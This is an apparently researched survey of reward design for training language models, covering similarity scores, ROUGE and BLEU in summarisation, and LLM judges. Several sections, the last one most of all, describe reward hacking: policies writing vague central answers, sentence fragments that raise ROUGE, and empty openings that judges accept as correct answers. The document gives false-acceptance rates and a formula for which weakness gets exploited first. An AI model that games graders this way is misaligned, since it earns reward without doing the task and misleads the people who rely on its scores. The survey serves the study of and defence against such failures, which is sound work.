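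Rui and colleagues report larger gains of 11.4% on the three datasets they trained on and 5.7% on five others. They first trained their model on closed questions with an exact-match reward and only then switched to the blended reward, so these figures don't isolate the effect of similarity.

### Outputs that resemble every reference

A policy may also find a text that scores well whatever the reference is. This has happened in machine translation with BLEURT, a network that Google trained to predict how people would rate a translation against a reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues trained translation systems to maximise several automatic metrics. With BLEURT and another neural metric, BARTScore, the systems learned to produce outputs that scored highly against almost any reference, regardless of the source sentence. The researchers attributed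 this to biases in the metrics' training data and to the metrics' design, and found that token-level constraints made training more robust.

BLEURT predicts a rating and does not measure an angle, but plain cosine similarity has a related weakness, which a short calculation brings out. Suppose that the references for many different questions have an average cosine of c with each other. A vector pointing in their average direction then has an average cosine of √c with all of them. If c is 0.5, that is 0.71. Now let a policy be right with probability p, earning 1, and otherwise give an answer no closer to the reference than some other question's reference, earning c. Trying to answer pays better than always writing the central text only if

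p + (1 − p)c > √c, which simplifies to p > √c / (1 + √c)

At c = 0.5, a specific answer earns more on average than the central one only if the policy is right more than 41% of the time. The calculation assumes that some text has that central vector, and it underestimates the reward for wrong answers that are near neighbours of the correct one, which earn more than c. Still, it shows why a policy that is often wrong can earn more by giving a vague or typical answer.

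Liu and colleagues saw something like this in training. Their model began repeating types of answer that had earned high rewards before, even when they were wrong, and neglected correct alternatives that had earned less. They do not report how often this happened. To counter it, they used a round of supervised training on worked reasoning, with examples chosen to cover many kinds of question.

The mixed-language outputs in the Tibetan study are a less clear case. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call them reward hacking, but when they trained with BLEU and embedding similarity and no script check, similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.23. If the encoder used for the reward also produced these scores, the policy had not learned to exploit it, and the run looks more like a training collapse than reward hacking.

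A cut-off offers some protection against central answers. With c at 0.5, any τ above 0.71 would give the central text no reward on a typical question. But it would also give no reward to a correct name that the encoder places at 0.70, as in the invented scores for "Vermivora chrysoptera", while the wrong answer "blue-winged warbler", at 0.92, would keep most of its reward.

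## What did summarization show about training on a similarity score?

Researchers were already training summarizers on similarity to a reference in 2017, usually with ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words and phrases. In the early experiments, scores rose while people found the summaries worse. Results with larger models since 2025 have been mixed. Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether the references are better than what the model being trained already writes.

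### Counting shared words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 F1 is token F1 under another name, apart from details of normalisation, and ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to 2-grams. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × length of that series / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

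BLEU comes from machine translation. Let pₙ be the share of the summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference, counting none of them more often than the reference contains it. With the usual equal weights,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which prevents a very short text from scoring well on precision alone. For a summary of c words and a reference of r words, it is 1 if c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

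If the reference is "The council closed the bridge after a storm" and the summary is "The council closed the road after a storm", the summary matches seven of eight words, five of seven 2-grams, three of six 3-grams and one of five 4-grams. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 and BLEU is (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.0625^(1/4) = 0.50. The next table compares this wrong summary with a correct one.

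| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council closed the road after a storm" (wrong) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| "After a storm, the council shut the bridge" (correct) | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The correct summary gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no 4-gram with the reference, and BLEU multiplies the precisions for each n-gram length, so a single zero makes the score zero. Many programs add a small amount to the counts to avoid this. A label such as "golden-winged warbler" needs that adjustment even when it matches the reference exactly, because it has fewer than four words.

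A summary can differ from its reference in wording, in the order of its sentences and in the facts it includes. If each of three sentences has four good wordings and any order works, there are 4³ × 6 = 384 good versions with the same facts. Supervised training raises the probability of only one of them. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gave this as a reason to train instead on ROUGE, which tolerates some reordering and paraphrase.

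### Higher scores and less readable summaries

Paulus and colleagues worked with about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose reference summaries averaged 53 tokens. They first trained a small network to copy the references. During reinforcement learning, the network wrote two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by always choosing the most likely next word. The update made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable otherwise. Another version combined this objective with the earlier one of copying the references.

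Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The policy trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest scores but the worst ratings. Its summary of a Formula One story had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary, but it ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." ROUGE doesn't check grammar, so a fragment can raise the score if it contains enough of the reference's words. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

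Adding the supervised objective made the summaries slightly more readable than supervised training alone and kept 55% of the gain in ROUGE-1. That objective teaches the network to predict the next word, which discourages broken sentences.

### Optimising for what people prefer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replaced ROUGE with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries people would prefer. They showed labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 choices. The reward model gives each summary a score, and its training minimises

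loss = −log σ(score of the preferred summary − score of the other)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The researchers then trained a policy on these scores with PPO, subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

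The comparison between ROUGE and the reward models used selection instead of reinforcement learning. A supervised model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and a program kept the one that scored highest on the measure being tested. As the number of candidates grew, human preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than preference for those chosen by any of the reward models. Selection doesn't change the model, so this is only indirect evidence about ROUGE as a training reward.

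ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with the labelers on about 57% of pairs written by the supervised models but only 50% of pairs written by the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model still agreed with the labelers on 62% of the pairs from that policy.

Too much optimisation also made the reward model a poor guide to summary quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, weakening the penalty on drift each time. Human ratings first rose and then fell while the predicted ratings stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. They measured drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability. Their final policies had drifted by 14 and 18. A policy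 that had drifted by 250 produced long, badly written summaries, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

The reward models had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary raised the smaller model's score 66% of the time.

The study also casts doubt on the references that Paulus and colleagues used. Labelers rated the first three sentences of the CNN and Daily Mail articles 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the reference summaries only 5.54, partly because the references were shorter. In 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. Training on the ROUGE reward had therefore pushed the policy's summaries to resemble texts that people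 liked less than the article's opening sentences.

### Three results from 2025

Two studies that share an author tested overlap rewards on larger models and reached opposite conclusions. Both used general instructions, and summarization was at most a small part of these.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained 1.5B and 3B Qwen models with GRPO on about 30,000 prompts whose reference answers averaged 185 words. They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with two learned rewards, PrefBERT and GRM. PrefBERT is a 150-million-parameter network, which they trained on 19,000 rated answers, that reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating. GRM is a 3B preference model that doesn't use the reference. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers scored a sample without knowing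 which model had written each answer.

| Reward | GPT-4's mean score, 1.5B | GPT-4's mean score, 3B | Answers people scored 4 or 5, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 51.0% |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 31.7% |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse by GPT-4's scores. Human scores rose by about four points at 3B, which is within sampling error for 150 prompts. Training on PrefBERT did clearly better by both GPT-4's scores and human scores. (The paper's overall human score for PrefBERT is lower than its score for any of the three datasets, so at least one number must be wrong, but PrefBERT leads either way.) The GRM results show why human ratings are needed. The policy trained on GRM learned to write answers averaging 710 words, compared with 258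 for PrefBERT's, and GPT-4 rated them highly while people did not.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the favourable result for overlap. The researchers first checked how often users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses, preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references written by strong models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8B reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

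They then used BLEU as the GRPO reward on 5,000 prompts, each with one reference. The prompts came from a pool in which people wrote about 45% of the references and language models wrote the rest. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Model | Before training | BLEU reward | Reward model | Supervised, same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
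| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

Training on BLEU worked nearly as well as training on the reward model, and worked better on Llama. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B policies without knowing which policy wrote which answer. One found the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Random rewards raised the 7B model's score by only one point and lowered the 3B model's by four, so the gains depended on BLEU.

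But supervised training on the same references did as well as BLEU-rewarded training on Llama, and better on both Qwen models, once both ran for the same number of steps. If the references are good enough for BLEU to work as a reward, a developer may get the same benefit by training the model to copy them.

*Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 3B and 7B Qwen models on medical questions, and training on those with free-text answers collapsed when BLEU was the reward. The references could be whole sentences, but the policy tended to put only a short fact in its answer field. In one case the policy wrote "6:01" when the reference was a 20-word sentence ending in "about 6:1", and its BLEU was 0.01. Writing "6:1" would hardly have helped, because if that counts as one word, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by exp(1 − 20), or about six billionths.

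The policy could in principle have learned to write longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to its failure to find any that earned a higher reward. They replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and a word-level match score, and counted an answer as correct if this average passed a threshold. After training with this reward, the 3B model's ROUGE-L rose from 17.2 to 39.7 and its match score from 52.9 to 69.8. Both scores are part of the reward, so they don't show how many answers were medically right. The experiment also doesn't show whether supervised training beforehand would have prevented the collapse, because it changed the reward and not the starting model.

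### When does overlap make a useful reward?

An overlap reward pulls the policy towards the references, so it should help when they are better than the policy's own answers and hurt when they are worse. The two instruction studies fit this account. Li and colleagues started from models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Their references included casual Reddit answers and the output of an older OpenAI model, and supervised training on them cut the 3B model's score from 3.59 to 2.59. Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no such tuning, and supervised training on their references raised the average scores of all three models. In both studies, supervised training and the overlap reward moved the automatic scores in the same direction. A short supervised run is therefore a quick way to check the references before building an overlap reward.

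No one has yet tested this account by training a weak and a strong starting model on the same references. The closest evidence is that every BLEU-trained model still scored below the official instruction-tuned version of the same model, by 6.6 points for the 7B Qwen. The official versions might not have improved, or might have got worse, if trained on the same references.

Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on four different sets of 1,000 prompts. Its average score was 34.3 before training. It rose to 45.3 with the prompts where the model's first answers had the lowest BLEU, 40.7 with a random selection and 38.8 with middling prompts, but fell to 33.4 with the highest-scoring ones. So the model gained most from prompts where its first answers least resembled the references.

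They also varied who wrote the references:

| Source of the references | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Original mixture of human and model answers | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The length of the references probably explains these results better than the strength of the model that wrote them. Llama's references were almost as useful as Claude's, while those from Gemini, the strongest of these models by Chatbot Arena's ranking, barely improved the policy. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could write at most 512. In the earlier comparison with users' choices, BLEU also agreed with people less when the reference and the answers differed more in length (a correlation of −0.78). Training on shortened Gemini answers would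 test this explanation directly, but the study didn't do so. The collapse in *Med-U1* looks like a more extreme case of the same length mismatch.

Adding references increased BLEU's agreement with users but didn't make it a better reward. The policy trained on references from five sources did slightly worse than the one trained on the original single references.

A fluent starting model probably matters too. Paulus and colleagues' network had learned to write only from news summaries, whereas the Qwen and Llama models had been trained on vast amounts of text and so were probably less likely to produce fragments. Chang and colleagues credit BLEU's success to stronger models, better references and better training algorithms, but they did not separate their effects. Before training with BLEU, they gave Llama a round of supervised training so that it could handle chat prompts, but the same training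 made the Qwen models worse.

Training length is the least tested part of the explanation. Chang and colleagues stopped after one pass through 5,000 prompts, or 1,250 steps, and say they did not explore longer training. Stiennon and colleagues saw quality peak and then fall, both when they selected summaries by ROUGE and when they trained on a learned reward. Quality may peak in a similar way when training on BLEU, but only after more than 1,250 steps.

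### Summarizers in 2026

Some newer systems keep ROUGE but limit how the policy can raise it. *LexLattice* (2026) uses the average of three ROUGE scores as the reward, but its policy only selects whole paragraphs from the document until it fills a word budget. The policy therefore cannot earn reward with the sentence fragments that Paulus and colleagues saw, or by exceeding the budget. *SumRank* (2026), which trains a summarizer to help a search engine rank long documents, penalizes drift from the supervised model, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

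Other systems need no reference summary. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a model that keeps a running summary during a long task, and part of the reward depends on whether the task later succeeds. In *SUMONE* (2026), a second model uses the summary to reconstruct hidden parts of the original text. The reward rises with the accuracy and completeness of the reconstruction and falls with the length of the summary. Without the length penalty, the policy could increase its reward by keeping most of the text.

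## How well does an LLM judge recognise an equivalent answer?

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and can draw on its own knowledge, so it may recognise paraphrases and aliases that string comparison misses. On short factual answers, judges have agreed with people on more than 90% of verdicts, and small judges have done almost as well as large ones. Agreement is lower when there is no reference answer and the judge has to assess a vaguer quality.

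### What the judge reads and returns

The policy usually writes reasoning before its answer, so a program first extracts the answer, often from between two markers. The program then puts the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer into a fixed prompt for the judge. The judge returns a verdict, which the program converts into a reward, such as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

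Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, give the full text of such a prompt. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, and they adapted the prompt from SimpleQA, an earlier set of short factual questions. It has four parts:

1. The task, which is to grade a predicted answer against a "gold target" (the reference answer).
2. Examples of correct and incorrect answers, with reasons.
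3. Rules for special cases.
4. The new question and the two answers, with an instruction to reply only "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect.

Under the rules, capitals, punctuation, grammar and word order don't matter. An answer may leave out what the question implies, so "San Francisco" is accepted for "San Francisco, California" when the question asks for a city. Misspelt names pass if they clearly refer to the same person. A number must be right to the last significant figure of the reference, so "124k" matches "120k" but "113k" does not. Hedging is allowed if the answer includes the whole reference and nothing incorrect.

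Some of these rules conflict with the examples. The prompt accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres, although the rule about significant figures would reject it. It also accepts "malia obama (born on July 4, 1998)" when the reference contains only the name, although another rule rejects details that the judge can't check against the reference. Two judges may resolve such conflicts differently.

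Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran have the judge grade each item of a list separately, because a judge given the whole list tends to accept it when most items look plausible. A program first pairs each item with a reference item by word overlap. The researchers checked 3,313 pairings by hand and found that 3,303 were correct.

The extraction step can also cause false rejections. In one of their examples, a model listed three basketball teams and gave their tournament results in a sentence after the list. The program ignored that sentence, so all three results counted as wrong.

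### The six warbler answers

Suppose the question about the bird photograph is "What species is this?" The next table applies the *ListQA* rules to the six answers.

| Answer | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Golden-winged Warbler." | correct | nothing further |
| "Vermivora chrysoptera" | correct | whether the judge knows the scientific name |
| "warbler" | incorrect | the rule that an answer must contain the reference's important information |
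| "bird" | incorrect | the same rule |
| "blue-winged warbler" | incorrect | whether the judge treats it as a different species |
| "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" | unclear | whether the second name counts as incorrect information |

The verdicts on "warbler" and "bird" depend on the prompt. Both would pass if the judge were instructed to accept any true answer. The wording of the question also matters. If the question were "Which warbler is this?", "golden-winged" would be enough, because the question already contains the word "warbler".

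The hedge is literally true, since the bird is one of the two species, and it contains the whole reference. But in one of the prompt's examples, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" counts as incorrect because Susan is wrong, and a judge could reject the hedge because of the second warbler. A developer can settle this by adding a rule that an answer is incorrect if it names more candidates than the question asks for.

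A judge may reject a correct name that was missing from its training data, such as "Vermivora chrysoptera", whatever grading rules the prompt contains. If the developer has a set of aliases, the program can add them to the reference answer in the prompt.

### Verdicts and scores

A judge can also return a graded score. The developer can ask for a number between 0 and 1, ask for one of several levels (judges of class names have used as many as six), or use the judge's own probabilities. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a model trained to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", with the probability of "Yes" as the score. Another version writes out its reasoning first, and the researchers combine several of its attempts by majority vote.

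A graded score can give "warbler" some credit in a group where no answer is fully right. But it also produces unwanted differences between answers that are all correct. Binary verdicts leave the policy unchanged for such a group. With graded scores, GRPO would magnify even tiny differences, as it does with closely spaced similarity scores, and favour whichever wording made the judge most confident.

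The judge in *Generative Verifiers* doesn't use a reference answer. The share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4% when a nine-billion-parameter judge chose among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. A judge can check each step of a mathematics solution, but a short factual answer has no steps to check, so without a reference the judge must have learned the answer in training.

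### Agreement with people and between judges

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade the 3,313 list items that three models wrote in response to about 200 questions. Their judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the people on 92.8% of items. Most of the items were wrong, so a judge that rejected about as many items at random would have agreed on roughly 65%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.793.

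A much simpler rule, accepting every item with a ROUGE-1 score of at least 0.5, agreed with the human graders on 89.3% of items (kappa 0.735), compared with 92.8% for the judge. The gap was small, probably because most items were names, dates and titles, which leave little room for paraphrase. The human graders also used the same criteria as the judge, so the 92.8% measures how well the judge applied those criteria, not whether they suit a particular task.

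Smaller judges can be nearly as accurate as larger ones. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) compared a 4B judge with a 235B one on several sets of answers, using a prompt adapted from earlier work that found 98% agreement with people. The two judges' accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, mostly because the 4B judge rejected some less obvious rewordings.

Small judges are not always stricter, though. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran regraded Claude Opus 4.6's answers to all 9,045 questions, a 4B judge gave an average score of 0.354, compared with 0.346 from the 120B judge. The two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.022 on average. Many of the answers were probably easy to grade, since each judge gave nearly 40% of them zero.

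For a reward, the type of mistake matters more than the overall rate. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's models as judges of 1,176 short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which costs a fifth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same verdict on 1,148 of them, or 97.62%. When the researchers examined the 28 disagreements, they found that Flash-Lite had wrongly rejected 11 answers and wrongly accepted four, while Flash had wrongly rejected 13. In total, 24 of the 28 mistakes were false rejections. This count leaves out any answers that both judges got wrong.

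The same judge can also give the same answer different scores. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran graded three models' answers five times each, with some randomness in the judge's output. The average scores moved by less than 0.002, but for 10% to 14% of the questions the score changed at least once. These changes hardly affect a benchmark, but they add noise to training. If a judge rejects one of eight correct answers by chance, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven +0.38. Removing the randomness makes the verdicts repeatable, but then a wrong verdict recurs whenever the policy gives the same answer.

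Expert-written references also seem to make judges agree more often. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that different language models gave highly consistent yes-or-no verdicts on answers to questions from medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education, as long as an expert had written the reference answer.

### Vaguer qualities, with no reference answer

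*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B agent to find and use software tools for tasks that often ask for several things at once. An LLM judge grades the agent's work without a reference answer. It receives the task, the tool results and the agent's final answer, then answers three questions with "yes", "partial" or "no", and only "yes" counts. To test the judge, the researchers labelled 100 records of completed tasks by hand and measured how often its verdicts matched their labels.

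| Question | 235B judge | 27B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: does the answer correctly provide everything the task asked for? | 89% | 89% |
| Faithfulness: do the tool results support the answer's claims about them? | 83% | 76% |
| Utility: do the tool results contain enough evidence for the task? | 81% | 78% |

With only 100 records, each figure is uncertain by six to eight points or more in either direction. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance agreement, which could be high if most of the human labels were "yes".

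The reward combines the three verdicts, so a mistake on any one of them can change it. An answer earns the full 1.5 only if all three are "yes". An answer that deserves 1.5 gets 0.5 if the judge is wrong about quality or utility, and 0 if it is wrong about faithfulness. If the larger judge's mistakes on the three questions were independent, all three verdicts would be right for only 0.89 × 0.83 × 0.81 = 60% of answers. The true share is probably higher, because one difficult record can cause several mistakes, but it can't exceed 81%, the lowest of the three accuracies.

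The agent's success rate on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, still rose from 31.9% after it had learned from demonstrations to 49.7% after reinforcement learning. The reward also included checks on the agent's planning and tool calls, so the improvement can't be credited to the judge alone.

### Does training on a judge's verdicts help?

Wan and colleagues trained a 7B search agent with token F1 as the reward, then trained it again with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the reward, keeping everything else the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded both versions on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks.

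The judge reward did clearly better over three runs, but the researchers show the difference only as a pair of learning curves, without a figure. With token F1, the agent answered 61.40% of the questions correctly. Training with the judge reward, a different update rule, and harder and cleaner questions raised this to 69.86%. The other two changes also helped, so the judge reward alone added less than 8.5 points. Letting the agent recover from malformed tool calls during testing brought the final score to 71.07%.

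The researchers also looked at where token F1 had gone wrong:

| Reference | Answer | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 June 1943" | "June 3, 1943" | 0.67 | no |
| "Lauren McGraw Wagner" | "Laurel McGraw Wagner" | 0.67 | no |
| "the Trojan side" | "Trojans" | 0.00 | yes |
| "2" | "Second" | 0.00 | yes |
| "56000" | "56,000" | 0.00 | yes |

(The prompt in *ListQA* might accept "Laurel" as a misspelling, which shows again how much a verdict can depend on the rules.)

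The answer in the last row didn't need a judge, because SQuAD's normalisation would have produced an exact match. If the training reward used the same program, part of the judge's advantage came from being compared with a weak version of token F1.

The training judge and the test judge are also closely related Gemini models, so the agent could have learned wordings that both accept too readily. However, it did about equally well when the researchers used GPT-5-Nano, a cheap OpenAI model, as the training judge, so a quirk of the Gemini models is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Training also stopped after 320 steps. The fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues used failed only after about 450, so a longer run might have exposed more weaknesses.

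Since a judge cannot make up for bad references, Wan and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check for unclear questions and wrong or incomplete references. This check removed 62% of the original training questions and 39% of a harder set they had added. Some removals may have been mistakes.

Token F1 can still be a sensible training reward. Saparina and Lapata used their 4B judge only for testing and trained on token F1, which was much faster to compute and gave an effective signal. They did not train a second policy on the judge's verdicts, so their results don't show whether that would have worked better.

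### Judges trained for the task

A general-purpose model can act as a judge with only a prompt, but some developers train a model for the task. Su and colleagues trained a 7B judge that works across several subjects without extensive labelling in each one. The policies they trained on its verdicts gave better free-text answers than much larger open models, including Qwen2.5-72B. *General-Reasoner* (2025) also used a trained judge with GRPO. Its models were about as good at reasoning as others that had gone through an extra stage of supervised training.

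Neither comparison isolates the judge's effect, because both projects also trained their policies on questions from the subjects they tested, which could explain much of the gain. The clearest evidence that a trained judge helps is still TinyV, which raised average accuracy by about three points compared with the same rules alone.

Any judge has drawbacks that string comparison doesn't. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists three: the developer needs a strong judge, has to keep it in memory throughout training, and has to guard against a policy that learns to exploit it. A small trained judge uses less memory but may be no harder to exploit, as the failure of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge showed.

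### Rules first, judge second

One way to cut the cost is to call the judge only when a rule can't decide. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes a search agent rewarded this way. A program first tries exact match and similar checks, such as whether two numbers or sets are equal. If a check succeeds, the answer earns 1. If the result is inconclusive, usually because of a paraphrase, an alias, another language or a different format, a judge gives a score between 0 and 1. The team starts with rules because it considers them precise and sure to give the same result every time, and considers a judge more flexible but less stable.

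Suppose the rule accepts a share t₁ of correct answers and f₁ of wrong ones, and the judge accepts t₂ and f₂ of the correct and wrong answers that remain. Together they accept

t = t₁ + (1 − t₁)t₂ of the correct answers
f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂ of the wrong answers

With t₁ = 0.60, f₁ = 0.01, t₂ = 0.90 and f₂ = 0.02, the combined rates are t = 0.96 and f = 0.03. The difference t − f, which sets the speed of learning when mistakes are random, rises from 0.59 with the rule alone to 0.93. The judge corrects most of the rule's false rejections. It can't correct the rule's false acceptances, because it only receives answers the rule rejected, and it adds a few false acceptances of its own.

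The first rule has to be strict because the answers it accepts never reach the judge. Exact match accepts very few wrong answers, apart from those that match a wrong reference. Containment match would also accept a hedged answer that includes the reference. The developer could send accepted answers to the judge too, but then the rule would save no judge calls.

The saving is smallest early in training. With the same rates, the rule accepts 13% of answers from a policy that is right 20% of the time, so the judge must check the other 87%. When the policy is right 80% of the time, the judge checks 52%. Even so, the added compute can be modest if the judge is small, as it was with TinyV.

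Combining a rule that gives exact matches a reward of 1 with a judge that gives other answers graded scores can also penalise a correct paraphrase. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, seven match the reference exactly, and the judge gives the eighth a score of 0.9. GRPO gives the paraphrase an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been wrong. *SearchArt* uses a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is correct, which should prevent this extreme case. In groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, the paraphrase would still earn slightly less than the reference wording, so the policy would drift towards that wording. Rounding the judge's score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference.

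## How do models learn to satisfy the judge without answering?

A policy rewarded by an LLM judge can learn to write worthless answers that the judge accepts. Policies have done this with empty openings, decorative formatting, refusals and very short answers.

### Openings with nothing after them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem by accident while training a policy on questions with reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, judged whether the policy's responses agreed with the reference answers. The responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy drifted far from the original model. It had stopped solving the questions and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge accepted them.

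The researchers then tested 12 judges on questions from five datasets. They used ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false acceptance. Some of the responses were introductory phrases, and the rest were blanks or single punctuation marks.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
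| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, from *General-Reasoner* | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| The 7B judge of Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues trained the two Master-RM judges to resist such responses. They started from the 160,000 judged answers Su and colleagues had used for their own judge. For 20,000 of these, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new step-by-step solution, and the researchers kept only its first sentence and labelled it incorrect. None of the ten test responses appeared among these examples.

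Master-RM 7B and Su and colleagues' judge both started from Qwen2.5 7B, so the table also shows the effect of adding truncated answers to the training data. Training on ordinary judging data lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding truncated answers lowered it to 0.1%. The untrained model used a different prompt, which may explain part of the first drop. Truncated answers lowered the worst case more, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human graders barely changed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

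The prompt also has a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out and showed Qwen2.5 72B only the response and the reference, false acceptances on the MATH benchmark fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. On open questions from many fields, they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Huang and colleagues also left the question out of their prompt for general-purpose judges, which may explain why the same model accepted only 1.2% on average when they tried 13 kinds of contentless answer on mathematics problems. Their prompt for fine-tuned judges included the question, which may be part of the reason their fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit than the model it came from. For short free-text answers, though, the judge often needs to see the question.

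Asking the judge to reason before its verdict does not reliably reduce false acceptance either. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5 7B.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two open models released in 2026 as judges, using 14 contentless answers, each of a different kind, on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each one on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected almost everything except a single stray symbol, which it accepted on 84.7% of the problems. Neither judge was given the question, so withholding it does not remove every weakness.

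### Which weakness does a policy exploit first?

A judge's weakness matters only if the policy writes the kind of response that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into one number:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

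To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5B policy on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. The original model almost never wrote contentless answers, so in 33 of the runs they first taught it the patterns with a short round of supervised training. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and each time it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs.

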